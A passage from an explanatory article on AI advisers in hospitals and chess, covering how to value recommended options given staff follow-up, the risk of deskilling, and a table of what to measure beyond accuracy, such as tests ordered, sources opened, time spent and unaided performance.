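An adviser should therefore value each option by what the person is likely to do next. For the patient with a possible infection, the top option in the display was to start the drug, run the test and stop if the result is negative. This is worth 2.65 points if staff always read a negative result and stop the drug, but only 0.75 if they never do. Testing before treatment is worth 1.90, so starting the drug first is better only if staff act on more than about 61% of negative results. This assumes that staff who test first reliably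 start the drug after a positive result, which a hospital should also check.

The best option to recommend can change if the person will get more help later. In the simulations, Stockfish's moves became the better choice once the software chose enough of the player's moves, because the player no longer had to handle the difficult positions alone. For players rated 800, the software had to choose more than half of the moves, but for those rated 2400, about 5% was enough. Similarly, a hospital that sends a reminder about every negative result can recommend starting the drug with more confidence.

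Always recommending the easier option could keep people from learning to handle the harder one. Narayanan and colleagues warn that their method may slow the development of skill. Option-based advice can partly avoid this by listing both options and the follow-up each needs, such as "Someone must read the result at 4 p.m. and stop the drug if it is negative." A physician who can arrange this follow-up can then choose the better plan.

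### What to record besides accuracy

Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces an AI adviser should track follow-up tests, record reviews, verification and searches as well as final choices. The chess experiments add time and later performance to that list.

| What to record | What to compare | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tests ordered and records read | Cases with and without advice, separately for each message the system can give | Physicians stop looking after a reassuring message |
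| Sources opened | People who got an answer and people who got options or questions | The first answer ends the search |
| Time spent | The advised decision and the next few decisions | Quick agreement, then slow or poor decisions |
| Performance without advice | Before people start using the system, during its use and weeks after its withdrawal | People lose skills or fail to develop them |

A fall in testing isn't necessarily bad, because some tests can't change the decision. To find out whether the missing tests mattered, a hospital could order the usual test, if it is safe, for a random sample of patients whom the advice had steered away from it. The hospital could then measure how often the result changed the treatment and how much the patients gained. In the three-state example, a perfect test would change the treatment of 300 of the 900 patients whom the AI described as not severely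 ill, but each of those 300 would gain only 1 point.

Hospitals should also report results separately for each kind of patient. In the same example, a hospital that tracked only severely ill patients would see the share treated rise from 86% to 100% but miss the fall from 44% to zero among the mildly ill.

Total time can be misleading. After a revealed move, the chess players decided quickly and then spent longer on later moves, so the total might hardly change. A company that runs a chatbot can record which links a user opens but not whether the user phoned a nurse or asked a friend, so it would have to ask a sample of users what else they did.

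Withdrawing advice to test people's skills is easy in chess but risky with patients. Simulated cases are a safer way to test physicians. A hospital can also have physicians record a provisional decision before the advice appears, which measures their unaided judgement on real cases without withholding the advice. Physicians may put less effort into a provisional decision when they know the advice will appear within seconds, so simulated cases without advice are still a useful check.

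These measurements need to continue for months. The chess students used the button sparingly at first, and a one-week pilot would have missed most of the increase in use.
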